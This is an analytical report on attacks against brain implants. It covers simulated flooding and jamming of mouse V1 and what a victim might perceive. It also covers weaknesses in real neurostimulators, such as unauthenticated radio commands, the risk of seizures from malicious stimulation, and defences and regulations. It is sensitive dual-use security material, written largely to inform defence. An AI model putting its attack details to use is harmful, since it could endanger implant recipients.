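The lasting shifts need two further controls. The first would compare unattacked runs that use different LGN trials of the same stimulus, to measure the model's ordinary variation. The second would add one spike to one neuron and change nothing else. If the lasting shift percentage after one second is as high in that run as in a run with 57,731 flooded neurons, it reflects how sensitive the network is to any disturbance, however small.

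## What would the person or animal see?

The attack study counted spikes, so it gives no direct evidence of what a victim would see. López Madejska and colleagues discuss this only as future work, proposing to recreate temporary blindness or generate stimuli "where there were none". Experiments on people strongly support the second possibility, because electrical stimulation of V1 makes them see light. Brief blindness is plausible if jamming silences V1 as thoroughly as the simulation indicates. Lasting injury would depend on how electric current affects living tissue, which the simulation leaves out.

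### Spots of light

A person who receives a small current in V1 usually sees a phosphene, a spot of light not caused by anything in view. People often describe it as a round, white, featureless dot (van der Grinten, de Ruyter van Steveninck and colleagues, 2024, *Towards biologically plausible phosphene simulation*). It appears in the part of the visual field that the stimulated patch of cortex normally represents. Both sighted and blind volunteers have seen phosphenes, so the effect does not require the cortex to have lost its usual input.

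The current required depends on where the electrode sits. *A virtual patient simulation modeling the neural and perceptual effects* (Fine and Boynton, 2024) reanalysed trials in which electrodes on the brain's surface delivered 0.2 to 5 milliamperes. Electrodes that penetrate the cortex need far less, and van der Grinten and colleagues assume 40 to 120 microamperes in their example images. More current makes a phosphene brighter and wider. The spot is occasionally dark when the current is close to the threshold, which is the lowest current at which a person sees something half the time.

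A penetrating electrode activates an estimated tens to thousands of neurons. The smaller flooding attack has 57,731 targets, and a thousand is less than 2% of that, so the attack should be visible if its targets actually fire.

Practice also makes stimulation easier to detect. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks* cites an experiment in which Ni and Maunsell trained monkeys to detect stimulation of their visual cortex. Over a few thousand trials, the current they needed fell from about 50 to 5 microamperes. A first-time victim may therefore not notice stimulation that practised subjects can detect.

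Several electrodes together can produce more than a dot. People recognised letters when Beauchamp and others activated electrodes in sequence, and Chen and others evoked shapes in monkeys by activating many electrodes at once. *MindSight*, a 2026 paper on a visual prosthesis by Zou, Niu and colleagues, reviews both results and reports new experiments on macaques. The researchers inferred from eye movements that their monkeys needed at least 16 active channels to perceive a phosphene. People have seen phosphenes from single electrodes, so the number probably varies with the pulses, the implant and the task.

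Even the best of these percepts are crude. Existing prostheses can evoke simple symbols but not a house or a car, according to a researcher, Mehrer, on a web page from EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne. His group is using an artificial network to explore stimulation of higher visual areas, which process complex objects. An attacker using today's methods could add lights to someone's view, but not a convincing false pedestrian.

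### How few neurons can an animal notice?

If an animal's neurons contain light-sensitive proteins, researchers can use light to activate chosen cells far more precisely than with an electrode. The mice in *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?* could detect about 14 neurons firing about 10 spikes each, or about 140 spikes in total. These neurons were in touch cortex, not V1. Huber and others had earlier used less selective light and estimated a minimum of about 60 neurons and 300 spikes.

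Even flooding's smallest effect was about 69 times as many extra spikes as those mice needed, but differences between the two cases limit the comparison. The mice had learned to report the stimulation, and their 14 neurons sat close together and fired repeatedly. Flooding forces at most one spike from each target, and its targets are scattered across the whole model.

An animal may also notice a disturbance without seeing anything. In *Optoception*, mice learned to use light-driven brain stimulation as a cue for which way to go. They could do this with stimulation of either prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning, or the nucleus accumbens, which is involved in reward. They responded more accurately as the number of pulses rose from 1 to 20, although in the nucleus accumbens one pulse was sometimes enough. The mice had evidently learned to recognise some internal change, but there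 is no reason to think it was visual.

Experiments that activate neurons according to what they normally respond to give better evidence about what an animal sees. In 2019, Marshel and others trained mice to tell two orientations of stripes apart, then used light to activate V1 neurons tuned to one of them. The mice responded as they would to real stripes of that orientation. Flooding random neurons, as in the attack study, is unlikely to create a specific pattern.

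### From a pulse to a predicted percept

Fine and Boynton's model turns electrical pulses into an image of what the person should see. It first calculates how the response builds up over time. Each pulse charges a leaky integrator, much like the membrane in the simple neuron model, with a time constant of 0.3 ms. The peak charge represents how many cells near the electrode fire. If the previous pulse came very recently, the model weakens the response, because cells that have just fired are refractory.

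A slower, three-stage integrator with a time constant of 25 ms then blends the responses to successive pulses into one signal, R. The last step converts this into brightness:

brightness = 10 · tanh(s · R / 15.6)

Here s is the sensitivity of the particular electrode, and 10 is the top of the patients' rating scale. The tanh function rises almost linearly at first and then levels off, so doubling a strong stimulus adds little brightness.

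The model also works out where the light should appear. If I₀ is the current at the electrode and d the distance from its edge in millimetres, the current reaching a point on the cortex is

I(d) = I₀ / (1 + 675 · d²)

Stimulation falls to about 13% of its strength 0.1 mm from its source. Each point on the simulated cortex has a receptive field at a corresponding place in the visual field, and receptive fields are larger farther from the centre of gaze. One part of a receptive field responds best to light and another to dark. The model multiplies each receptive field by the strength of stimulation at its point on the cortex, and the sum of the results is the predicted phosphene.

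The model's predictions match patients' reports fairly well. The correlation between predicted and measured thresholds was 0.80 when experimenters varied pulse width and 0.77 when they varied frequency, and the correlation for brightness ratings was also 0.77. Squared, these correlations suggest that the model accounts for roughly 60 to 65% of the variation.

The pulse-width result is the most independent test, because Fine and Boynton took the 0.3 ms time constant from earlier physiology. For the other two results, they tuned parts of the model to data that overlap with the test. They set the refractory step using two of the three data sets on frequency, and the slow integrator and levelling-off using brightness data from the same study as the ratings. They also adjusted each electrode's sensitivity, so the threshold correlations show that the model reproduces the shape of the curves, but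 not that it can predict how much current a new patient would need.

Van der Grinten and colleagues' simulator draws each phosphene as a soft, round spot. It estimates the width of the activated cortex as

D = 2 · √(I / K)

where I is the current and K describes how easily the tissue responds. With Fine and Boynton's value for K, 675 microamperes per square millimetre, a current of 100 microamperes activates a patch 0.77 mm wide. Dividing by the length of cortex devoted to each degree of vision gives the size of the phosphene. Where that length is 2 mm, the spot is 0.38 degrees across, slightly narrower than the full moon.

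The simulator also keeps a memory of recent stimulation and subtracts it from the current, so phosphenes fade if the same electrode keeps firing. Fine and Boynton left out this fading because most of their data came from short bursts. An attacker trying to keep a false light visible for a long time would have to counteract the fading.

### What might flooding look like?

Both models simulate human vision and take electrical pulses as input, so they cannot process the attacked mouse spikes directly. Still, Fine and Boynton's equations allow a rough estimate if we treat flooding as a single pulse delivered everywhere at once. In a three-stage integrator with time constant τ, one pulse produces a peak of

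2 · e⁻² / τ = 0.27 / 0.025 s ≈ 10.8 per second

The response to a long train of 50 pulses a second settles at about 50 per second on the same scale. A single pulse therefore produces about a fifth of that response, ignoring the refractory step, which would weaken the response to the train somewhat. A current only just visible when delivered as a train would be invisible as a single pulse.

Random targeting should blur the percept further. In every part of the visual field that the simulated cortex represents, some targets prefer light and others dark, so their contributions would largely cancel. The cancellation would be incomplete because the model gives more weight to light preferences, which is consistent with phosphenes being nearly always bright. The most likely result is a faint, diffuse flicker over much of one half of the visual field. If most of the flooded neurons did not fire,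 as the spike totals suggest, the flicker would be fainter than one from a fully effective attack.

Better hardware might help an attacker less than expected. Fine and Boynton predict that the organisation of V1, rather than engineering, will soon limit the quality of prosthetic vision. Each electrode excites a mixture of cells that respond to different stimuli, so placing electrodes closer together does not by itself sharpen the image. The simulated attacker, who can control single neurons, would avoid this limit if they also knew what each neuron responds to, but flooding as tested does not use this knowledge.

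### Blindness for a tenth of a second

During jamming, the simulated V1 passes on almost nothing for 100 ms. Silencing all of V1 on one side should blind the opposite half of the visual field, much as damage there does, but only briefly. An attack on just the simulated cylinder would affect only the part of that half that the cylinder represents.

A gap of 100 ms might go unnoticed, since people rarely notice their own blinks, which cover the eyes for at least that long. However, the brain could not prepare for an attack as it can for a blink.

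Whether the gap does any harm probably depends on what happens during it. A magnetic pulse over the back of the head briefly disturbs V1. If the pulse comes about a tenth of a second after a letter flashes on a screen, people often cannot name the letter. The pulse has much less effect if it comes well before or after that. Using light to silence V1 in mice also makes them worse at detecting faint patterns and small changes in orientation. By analogy, jamming could hide a brief event, such as a brake light coming on, if the victim looked away before V1 recovered. It would probably matter less for a parked car, because the victim could still see the car 100 ms later.

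The end of a jamming attack may be more noticeable than the gap in vision it causes. The burst of spikes that follows jamming is synchronous, like the firing an electrode causes when it produces a phosphene, so a victim might see a flash and never realise that anything had been missing.

Electrical stimulation tends to work in the opposite order, with brief excitation followed by longer-lasting inhibition. Damart and Antolík (2025), in *Neural Dynamics and Non-Linear Integration*, reproduced this typical response by simulating electrodes in a spiking model of V1. With real electrodes, an attempt at flooding might therefore cause a spot of light and then a short period of reduced sensitivity in the same place. That would make the two attacks less distinct, because stimulation alone could also suppress vision.

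Blocking V1 is more likely to remove everything in part of the visual field than to remove motion alone. *Visual Neurorestoration* (Cavaleri, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes two pathways that start in V1, one for location and motion and one for the colour and shape of objects. Silencing V1 would deprive both of input. People with akinetopsia, or motion blindness, see moving things as disjointed jumps or freeze frames, but *Akinetopsia* (Browne, Krabbendam and Blom) links this condition to V5, an area further along the motion pathway. Repeated short jamming of V1 might make movement look jerky, as a strobe light does, but the study tested only one attack per run. The early maze experiments, in which a mouse got lost, do not show what an animal would see, because an artificial network chose the mouse's moves.

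### Stimulating a cortex that is already watching

A blind person sees a phosphene against an empty background, but a sighted victim would see it in the middle of a scene. When Damart and Antolík activated several simulated electrodes at once, the resulting activity differed from the sum of what each electrode produced alone. An artificial input and a natural one may not simply add together either, so the victim might not see the phosphene overlaid on the scene like a reflection in a shop window.

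Damart and Antolík also compared the activity caused by stimulation with the model's response to drifting gratings. Stimulating cells that prefer one orientation made the network's activity moderately more like its usual response to that orientation, and using more electrodes increased the similarity slightly. They concluded that current methods are unlikely to produce anything but phosphenes. They did not combine stimulation with a grating, so we cannot tell from their results whether a real grating would look tilted or faded during stimulation.

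López Madejska and colleagues did combine them, and flooding a quarter of the neurons added roughly four times as many spikes just after the film began as in its middle or during the grey screens. The same attack might produce a stronger percept just after a scene changes. But the change itself causes a great deal of activity, which could make an extra flash harder to notice. An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by stimulating at different delays after a picture appears and asking people to rate both the phosphene and the picture.

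### Turning attacked spikes into a picture

A decoder is a program trained to reconstruct a picture from the neural activity that the picture caused. *MEIcoder* (2025) describes one for mouse V1. One of its data sets pairs greyscale photographs of 36 by 64 pixels with the responses of 8,587 neurons. The researchers also trained the decoder on a simulated cat V1, using 45,000 pictures, and kept 250 for the final test. This shows that simulated spikes can be enough to train a decoder.

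Damart and Antolík applied the same idea to stimulation. They trained a decoder on their model's responses to natural images, then used it to turn the activity caused by simulated electrodes into an image. Zou and colleagues used predicted percepts to choose the stimulation. Their program sets a voltage for each electrode and estimates how the current spreads through the cortex. A decoder trained on recordings from monkey V1 then turns the estimated response into a picture, and a simulator by van der Grinten and colleagues draws the phosphenes that the same voltages should produce. The program adjusts the voltages until both images resemble the intended one.

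Researchers could adapt these methods to the attack study in four steps:

1. Show Billeh's model thousands of photographs and film frames, with new random input each time, and train a decoder on the spikes.
2. Test the decoder on new pictures without an attack, to learn how much its reconstructions normally vary.
3. Simulate a single electrode. If the decoder doesn't show a small bright spot, as patients report, its pictures of larger attacks deserve little trust.
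4. Leave the decoder unchanged, run flooding and jamming, and reconstruct the picture every 50 ms before, during and after each attack.

This would take a lot of computing. At ten pictures per three-second run, 45,000 pictures would need 4,500 runs, more than 12 times the 360 attacked runs in the original study. A decoder that only had to identify which of a few film frames or gratings the model was receiving would need far fewer runs.

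Decoding the film from the spikes would also help to interpret the shift percentage. The output of a decoder that counts spikes over 50 ms would hardly change if most spikes moved by a quarter of a millisecond. If the decoder still recovered the film with 50% of spikes shifted, the shifts would matter only if the brain relies on more precise timing. Training a second decoder on exact spike times would show whether those times contain information about the picture that the counts do not.

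Decoders produce a picture from any activity, even activity unlike anything in their training, and this weakness is especially serious here. With 1% of the usual spikes left during jamming, a decoder might return a grey blur simply because grey is the average of its training pictures. We could conclude that the spikes no longer identify the scene, but we still wouldn't know whether the victim sees grey, black or nothing unusual. Only a person can report that, which is why the comparison with phosphenes in the third step is so important.

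### Seizures and lasting injury

The simulation cannot show permanent harm because its neurons cannot die and an attack does not alter the connections between them. So the return of normal spike counts within about a second is not evidence that living tissue would recover.

Too much current can injure real cortex. Zou and colleagues cite five studies for the risks, which include neuron death, tissue damage, seizures and after-discharges. An after-discharge is abnormal activity that continues after stimulation stops and can develop into a seizure. To reduce these risks, their prosthesis uses a separate network that allows stimulation only when the camera image contains something important. López Madejska and colleagues cite earlier warnings that an attacker could damage brain tissue by overstimulating it.

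A seizure that starts in visual cortex often begins with flashing or coloured lights, so a victim might at first mistake it for phosphenes. If the seizure spread, the person could lose awareness or have convulsions, which is much more serious than seeing a false flash. Crude, strong stimulation would be enough to cause a seizure, so an attacker would not need to control individual neurons.

Flooding in the simulation did not resemble a seizure. Even with half the neurons targeted, the extra spikes soon died away. This is only slightly reassuring, because each attack lasted a single time step, many targets apparently did not fire, and Billeh's team had fitted the network to recordings from healthy mice. A more demanding test would flood the network 50 times a second for a second or two, then stop and check whether the neurons kept firing together. Repeating this with progressively weaker inhibition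 would show how close the network is to runaway activity.

To blind someone completely and permanently through V1, an attacker would have to destroy it in both hemispheres. A seizure would not be enough, and injury around one electrode would leave at most a blind spot in the part of the visual field that the damaged tissue represents. The flooding and jamming results provide no evidence that either attack could cause such extensive damage.

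## Could an attacker gain this control over a real implant, and what would stop them?

An attacker could probably take over some real brain stimulators, but would not gain the powers that López Madejska and colleagues gave their attacker. The largest cortical visual prosthesis reported in a person has 512 electrodes. Each electrode excites many cells at once and cannot reliably keep chosen neurons silent. With today's hardware, an attacker could make the user see false lights, lose artificial vision or, at worst, have a seizure.

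### Implants in people today

In a typical cortical visual prosthesis, a camera on glasses films the scene, a processor turns the pictures into patterns of electrical pulses, and a wireless link carries them to electrodes in or on the visual cortex. William Dobelle implanted 68 electrodes in a blind patient's visual cortex in 1978, according to Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Brain–Computer Interfaces*. Electrode counts have grown slowly since then. The table draws mainly on Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology*.

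| Prosthesis | Electrodes | Position | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orion | 60 | On the cortex | 6 people, followed for up to 6 years |
| ICVP | 400 in one person, 512 in the other | In the cortex | 2 people, one followed for 3 years |
| CORTIVIS | 96 or 100 | In the cortex | 4 people, followed for 6 months |
| Gennaris | Up to 473 | In the cortex | 3 sheep; human tests about to begin |
| Blindsight | Undisclosed | In the cortex | Monkeys |

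All of these devices are experimental. Orion's maker, Cortigent, plans a larger trial before applying for marketing approval, and the ICVP is in a phase 1 feasibility trial.

Neuralink's Blindsight gets the most publicity. In March 2025, Elon Musk promised a first human implant by the end of that year, but the company missed that deadline, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles* (2026). On 1 November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says Neuralink is ready to cure blindness* quoted him saying that the device was "ready from an engineering standpoint" and waiting for regulatory approval. A month later he wrote that the first implant was coming soon, but gave no date and named no patient. Infobae's *Elon Musk confirma que “pronto” llegará el chip cerebral de Neuralink* (2026) adds that Neuralink had not reported implanting Blindsight in a human by November.

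The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave Blindsight its Breakthrough Device Designation in September 2024, which speeds up the agency's review but does not authorise human implants or sales. The published evidence comes from monkeys. Zhou and colleagues report that stimulation made the animals look towards a virtual target in more than two-thirds of trials.

Neuralink's existing human implant, the N1, records from the brain to let paralysed people control computers. Because it only records, an attacker could not use it for flooding. On 1 December 2026, the company announced a pivotal trial of the N1 in 20 people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, according to Focus.ua's *Картинка с камеры сразу в мозг*.

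The visual implant closest to ordinary medical use works in the eye. Landymore (2026), in *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale*, reports that Science Corporation won approval to sell its retinal implant, PRIMA, in Europe. PRIMA has 378 pixels that turn near-infrared light projected from glasses into current. Its signals pass through surviving retinal cells and the optic nerve before they reach V1. An attacker who took over the glasses would therefore show the patient a false picture rather than directly force V1 neurons to fire.

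People who receive visual implants also differ from the simulated victim. Rush University's listing for a trial of wireless electrode arrays in the brain requires participants to have no more than bare light perception and at least a year of adjustment to blindness. The 2025 simulation attacked V1 while it was receiving a film through the LGN, but a blind recipient's V1 gets little or no such input. The nearest human equivalent would be a sighted epilepsy patient with a stimulator near the visual cortex, and NeuroPace's epilepsy implant has only eight stimulation channels.

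### Enough current, too little control

The smaller simulated attack controlled 57,731 neurons separately, about 113 for every electrode in the largest ICVP implant. Even if Blindsight used all 3,072 electrodes of an early Neuralink design, there would be about 19 of these neurons for every electrode.

This comparison understates the power of real hardware in one respect. A penetrating electrode excites an estimated tens to thousands of neurons, so 512 electrodes firing together might activate 57,731 neurons or more. An attacker could perhaps match the size of the simulated flooding, but could not choose which neurons to activate.

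The fluid between cells conducts electricity, so current spreads from the electrode tip in every direction and changes the voltage across every membrane it passes. Axons are especially easy to excite, and an axon near the tip may belong to a cell body some distance away. The electrode therefore activates a scattered set of cells, while many of their neighbours do not fire.

In CORTIVIS's first participant, the average current needed to produce a phosphene was 66.8 microamperes. According to van der Grinten and colleagues' formula, that current activates a patch of cortex about 0.63 mm wide. If human V1 were as densely packed as Billeh's mouse model, about 32,000 neurons would lie beneath that patch. The electrode would excite only some of them, and the attacker could not choose which. Even so, the participant could distinguish phosphenes produced by electrodes 0.4 mm apart, so percepts can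 differ even when the patches overlap. Electrodes on the surface of the cortex are coarser; in research that preceded Orion, pairs usually had to be more than 4 mm apart to produce two separate phosphenes.

Jamming is much harder to reproduce. A stimulating pulse typically lasts about 0.2 ms, and the device follows it with an equal pulse in the opposite direction so that charge does not build up. Holding a neuron below its threshold for 100 ms would take a steady current lasting 500 times as long as the pulse. Steady current causes chemical reactions at the metal surface that damage both electrode and tissue. It also would not silence every nearby neuron, because a current that lowers the membrane potential in one part of a cell raises it in another. An attacker could not rely on the inhibition that tends to follow a stimulating pulse, because it comes after a burst of spikes and the attacker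 cannot choose which cells it affects.

In a blind person who relies on a prosthesis, an attacker can easily produce a similar effect to the most technically demanding attack in the simulation. Stopping the device's pulses removes the artificial vision, although the cortex itself keeps working normally.

### What light-controlled neurons would change

Optogenetics uses light to excite or silence genetically modified neurons, depending on the protein they carry. With a silencing protein, a lamp that stays on for 100 ms could hold the modified cells below threshold without passing current through the tissue, which would remove the main physical obstacle to jamming.

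Taking over an implant would not automatically give an attacker control of single cells. Light scatters in brain tissue, so a simple light source reaches every modified neuron around it. Experiments that activate individually chosen neurons in mice use elaborate microscopes that nobody can yet shrink to fit in an implant. A device maker can also limit an attacker's options by choosing which gene to use. If the cells carry only a protein that excites them, an attacker cannot silence them directly, though activating inhibitory cells could still quiet their neighbours.

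The closest match to the simulated attacker's tool is a proposed network of tiny light-emitting implants that López Bernal and colleagues analysed in 2020. An external transceiver would receive a sequence specifying which implants should fire and when, and pass it to a second transceiver under the skull. An attacker who supplied a false sequence would control the stimulation.

### Weaknesses on paper and in the laboratory

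In *Brainjacking* (2016), Pycroft and colleagues analysed the risk to patients with deep brain stimulators, but did not break into a device. They distinguished blind attacks, which need no knowledge of the patient, from targeted ones, which exploit the patient's condition and the position of the electrodes. Blind attacks include switching off the stimulation, draining the battery and delivering enough current to injure tissue. Targeted attacks might worsen movement or alter mood. Flooding random neurons would be a blind attack.

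Two years later, in *Securing Wireless Neurostimulators*, Marin and colleagues tested the radio link between a widely used commercial neurostimulator and the unit that doctors use to program it. The messages were neither encrypted nor authenticated, so the stimulator could not check who had sent a command. They demonstrated several attacks on equipment in a laboratory. This is the strongest evidence that an attacker could gain the access assumed in the simulations, at least for one product. It does not show that an attacker could control single neurons, because such stimulators have only a handful of channels.

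López Bernal and colleagues' 2020 analysis covers more advanced designs but offers weaker evidence, because it draws on published descriptions. One design, neural dust, would scatter very small sensors through the cortex. The sensors would have too little computing power for encryption or authentication, and the design's transceivers had no authentication either, so an outsider might be able to power the sensors and read from them. The analysis also cites SweynTooth, a set of 12 flaws in Bluetooth Low Energy products, as an example of how an implant could inherit weaknesses from ordinary components.

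In *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues (2025) built a threat model, which describes who might attack a system and how. They expect the average patient to face mostly opportunistic attackers with little skill, and a prominent person to attract more determined ones. They consider remote attacks more likely than physical ones because the hardware is inside the skull. The possible consequences they list include unwanted brain stimulation and faulty visual processing that adds or removes images.

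Schroder and colleagues also reproduce a 2020 survey in which seven brain interfaces lacked encryption. They call these leading products on the market, but several were research designs, and Neuralink's had not yet entered human trials. They write that the danger is "not purely theoretical" and cite, among other work, the simulated attack on 450 neurons, which did not involve an implant. Their example of a real intrusion is a 2011 laboratory attack on an insulin pump.

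*Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (July 2026) extends the concern to the supply chain, where someone could tamper with a device's circuits or built-in software during manufacture, shipping or an update, before any patient receives it. The paper concludes that security research lags well behind the devices.

No malicious attack on a patient's neural implant appears to be publicly documented. This suggests that such attacks are rare, but it would be stronger evidence if implants reliably recorded intrusions. Schroder and colleagues point out that older medical devices treat every connection as authorised. A false command to such a device would look genuine in its records, and the patient's doctor might mistake the result for a malfunction.

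### Which defence blocks which step?

To cause harm, an attacker has to reach the implant, get it to accept commands, deliver damaging stimulation and keep the attack going. Each defence in the table works against one of these steps.

| Defence | Step it blocks | What can get past it | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited connectivity | Reaching the implant from a distance | An attacker nearby, or a compromised phone | Recommended, without a test |
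| Authenticated commands | Making the implant obey | A compromised device with valid credentials | Laboratory prototype |
| Signed updates | Replacing the implant's software | A stolen signing key, or a flaw in genuine software | Common in other electronics |
| Charge limits in hardware | Delivering damaging current | False lights within the limits | Used for patient safety, not tested against attackers |
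| Detection of abnormal activity | Continuing unnoticed | Activity that looks normal | Detection of epileptic activity during stimulation |
| Safe shutdown | Keeping the attack going | Harm done before shutdown | A feature of some designs |

Schroder and colleagues recommend that patients be able to switch off their implant's network connection, since the implant needs it only to transfer data or change settings. That advice doesn't suit a visual prosthesis, which needs a constant stream of data from its camera. The maker could still send that stream over a short-range link and leave the internet connection off except during updates.

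Authentication attaches a code to each command that only a device with the right secret key can produce. For stimulation, knowing who sent a command matters more than hiding its contents, and encryption alone doesn't necessarily show who sent it. If a 512-electrode implant receives one byte per electrode in each frame, a 16-byte code makes the message only 3% longer. Power is a tighter constraint than data size, because an implant must not heat the brain. Schroder and colleagues cite a low-power processor called HALO as proof that an implant can run encryption within its power budget.

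Doctors also need access in an emergency, perhaps at a hospital that has never seen the patient. Marin and colleagues proposed that the stimulator generate a temporary key from the patient's brain signals and send it to the programming unit over a separate, secret channel. They built a proof of concept, so authentication is one of the few defences here that researchers have tried on neurostimulator technology. The prototype doesn't show that the method would work reliably for years inside a patient.

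With signed updates, the manufacturer signs each software version, and the implant refuses any version whose signature does not match. Schroder and colleagues recommend that the implant check the update at download, transfer and installation, and return to a stable version if installation fails. It should not return to a version with a known security flaw. *Threat Vectors* also recommends giving each unit its own credential during manufacture, so that a counterfeit cannot pass as genuine.

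Both kinds of check can fail. According to *Threat Vectors*, an attacker within about a metre can sometimes disturb a chip so that it skips a security check. A much more ordinary failure would be malicious software on the patient's phone, since the phone already holds valid credentials. For these cases, the implant needs limits that no command can override.

A pulse of 66.8 microamperes lasting 0.2 ms carries about 13 nanocoulombs of charge. A circuit that cannot deliver much more than this protects the tissue around one electrode, regardless of the software's instructions. But if all 512 electrodes delivered that current together, the total would be 34 milliamperes, which might be dangerous even though each electrode stayed within its own limit. The hardware therefore also needs a limit on the total current. A cap of one-tenth of that total would allow about 51 electrodes to fire at once,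 so the designer would have to trade safety against the detail of the picture.

Visual cortex implants carry a risk of seizures even without an attacker. Zhou and colleagues describe interviews with the families of 12 of 16 people who had received such implants. Three of the recipients had suffered generalised seizures, which the researchers attributed to stimulation. One of Orion's six recipients also had an early seizure. If stimulation under medical supervision can cause seizures, malicious stimulation could too, so limits on charge and total current deserve more attention than defences against single-neuron attacks.

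Shutdown is safer for a visual prosthesis than for many implants because the user returns to a blindness they have already lived with. A person with Parkinson's disease, for example, may deteriorate quickly when deep brain stimulation stops. Suddenly losing artificial sight is still dangerous while crossing a road, so the device should warn the user by sound or vibration.

The switch must also work even if the software fails. In the early Neuralink design that López Bernal and colleagues describe, the only battery was in a unit worn behind the ear, so removing the unit cut the power. An implant with its own battery needs some other physical switch. The patient must also be able to restart the implant, or an attacker could use the switch to disable it until a surgeon intervened.

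### An attack or a change of scene?

A detector that looked only for a surge of spikes would do badly. Without any attack, the simulated V1 fired about 71,600 spikes in the first 100 ms of the film and about 101,200 during the white flash. Flooding half the network during the grey screen before the film produced a total of only about 45,200. An alarm set to go off above 101,200 spikes, so that the white flash did not trigger it, would miss 12 of the 18 flooding settings.

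A minimum spike count would work better against jamming. Each of the nine unattacked intervals had at least 10,700 spikes, and no jamming attack left more than about 6,200. An alarm triggered by any count below 8,000 would detect all 18 attack settings and stay off during all nine normal intervals. We should not expect it to do as well in a living brain, because we chose the threshold using the same results we tested it on.

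Spike timing is a better sign of flooding, because a change of scene makes neurons fire over tens of milliseconds, while flooding is meant to make its targets fire within 0.25 ms. Suppose a device recorded 100 randomly chosen neurons. At the rate seen when the film began, they would fire an average of about 0.08 spikes in total per 0.25 ms step. Flooding a quarter of the network should produce about 25 spikes among them in one step. The spike totals in some intervals suggest that only a quarter of the targets fired, which would produce about six. Real neurons often fire together, so false alarms would be more common than these averages imply.

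This approach is harder to use in real implants. Each electrical pulse briefly overwhelms nearby recordings, so the device may miss the spikes it needs to count. Normal prosthetic stimulation also makes groups of neurons fire in synchrony, so synchrony alone cannot identify an attack. Infobae describes Blindsight as designed purely for stimulation, so it may have no recordings to use.

A detector for rare attacks needs a very low false-alarm rate. People move their eyes about three times a second, and each movement changes the image on the retina, which adds up to about 170,000 changes in a 16-hour day. If a detector in a sighted person mistook one in 10,000 of these changes for an attack, it would shut the implant down about 17 times a day.

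A prosthesis has an advantage here because its camera records the scene. A separate checking circuit could calculate what stimulation the current picture should produce and compare it with the pulses at the electrodes. A real change of scene would alter both, so a mismatch would suggest a false stimulation command. The checker would need its own hardware, because an attacker who controls the main processor could feed it false readings. It would still miss an attack on the camera's picture, since the pulses would match the false image.

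The monitoring with the best experimental support detects harm rather than intrusion. According to Zhou and colleagues, ICVP researchers used scalp electrodes to detect epileptic activity in real time during stimulation. Such a system could stop a dangerous attack without recognizing it as an attack. It would probably miss an attack that produced only a few false phosphenes, and it would raise the alarm only after the abnormal activity had begun.

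Researchers could test the other detectors in Billeh's model by adding many ordinary cuts, flashes and simulated eye movements to the attacks. They should choose the alarm settings on one set of films and measure the errors on another. Each detector should receive signals from only the few hundred neurons that an implant might record.

### Duties in the United States and Europe

American and European rules place implants like these in their highest risk class, Class III. In the United States, cybersecurity guidance for device makers began as a recommendation in 2014, and a law passed in December 2022 made part of it compulsory for new connected devices.

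A manufacturer that applies to sell such a device must now provide a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, and a list of the device's software components. It must also maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and supply updates. It must fix critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible, outside the normal update schedule. The law doesn't prescribe a particular design, but FDA guidance recommends controls such as authentication, signed software, event logging and recovery after an attack.

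These legal duties apply to marketing applications, and no cortical visual prosthesis has yet reached that stage. *Mind the gap* (Wilkins, Coffin and colleagues, 2025) explains that a human trial of a high-risk implant instead needs an Investigational Device Exemption from the FDA. The agency reviews the device's safety before the trial begins and, in its guidance, asks sponsors for a shorter set of security documents than it does for marketing applications. The FDA's 2021 guidance on implanted brain-computer interfaces also calls for cybersecurity assessment, but it covers devices for patients with paralysis or amputation, not blindness.

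An ethics board must also approve the trial. Wilkins and colleagues write that most boards have no cybersecurity expert and may not realise that an attacker could alter a participant's brain activity as well as steal data. Finding a suitable consultant can delay a study. The protection of people who have cortical visual implants now therefore depends heavily on how well the FDA and a local board understand the problem.

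The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires makers to protect devices, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could stop them from working as intended. Makers must also develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security, and specify the security measures that users' equipment needs. Devices in clinical trials must meet the applicable safety requirements, except for the aspects under investigation. European law therefore explicitly applies security duties during trials, whereas the American statute applies from the application to sell. The EU's newer Cyber Resilience Act, which covers digital products, exempts devices that fall under the medical regulation.

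Schroder and colleagues want more specific regulations that would require authentication, separate permissions for reading data and changing settings, encrypted transmission, and updates that do not need surgery. They do not ask for an independent cap on total current, which would protect a visual-prosthesis user even if the other controls failed.

Long-term support may be the hardest duty to enforce. Schroder and colleagues expect brain implants to operate for 12 to 15 years, so security that is adequate at surgery may become obsolete while the device is still in use. About 400 people worldwide received Argus II, a retinal implant whose maker discontinued it in 2019 for financial reasons. A law can require a company to issue security updates, but if the company closes, its patients may be left with implants that nobody can update.

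## Can an image alone disturb a brain?

A picture can disturb a brain without an implant. The best-proven method is flashing images, which can trigger seizures in photosensitive people. Subtler changes to a picture can bias people's judgements and, in monkeys, drive small groups of neurons far beyond their usual activity.

### Small changes that sway a choice

Researchers usually make an adversarial image by adjusting pixels step by step until an artificial network gives a wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether such images also affect people. They designed the changes to fool ten networks at once and added a filter that imitates the eye's blurrier vision away from the centre of gaze. In the main test, they changed no pixel by more than 32 of its 255 brightness levels.

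Thirty-eight people saw each image for 63 or 71 ms, followed by a rapid series of random patterns that cut short the brain's processing of it. They then chose between two answers, such as cat and dog. They made more errors when a cat picture carried a change meant to make networks answer "dog" than when it carried the same change upside down. The upside-down pattern is equally strong but barely affects networks, so a general loss of picture quality is unlikely to explain the difference. Another test used slightly larger changes, of up to 40 levels, and offered two wrong answers. People asked to call an aeroplane a cat or a dog, for example, chose the answer favoured by the attack more often than chance.

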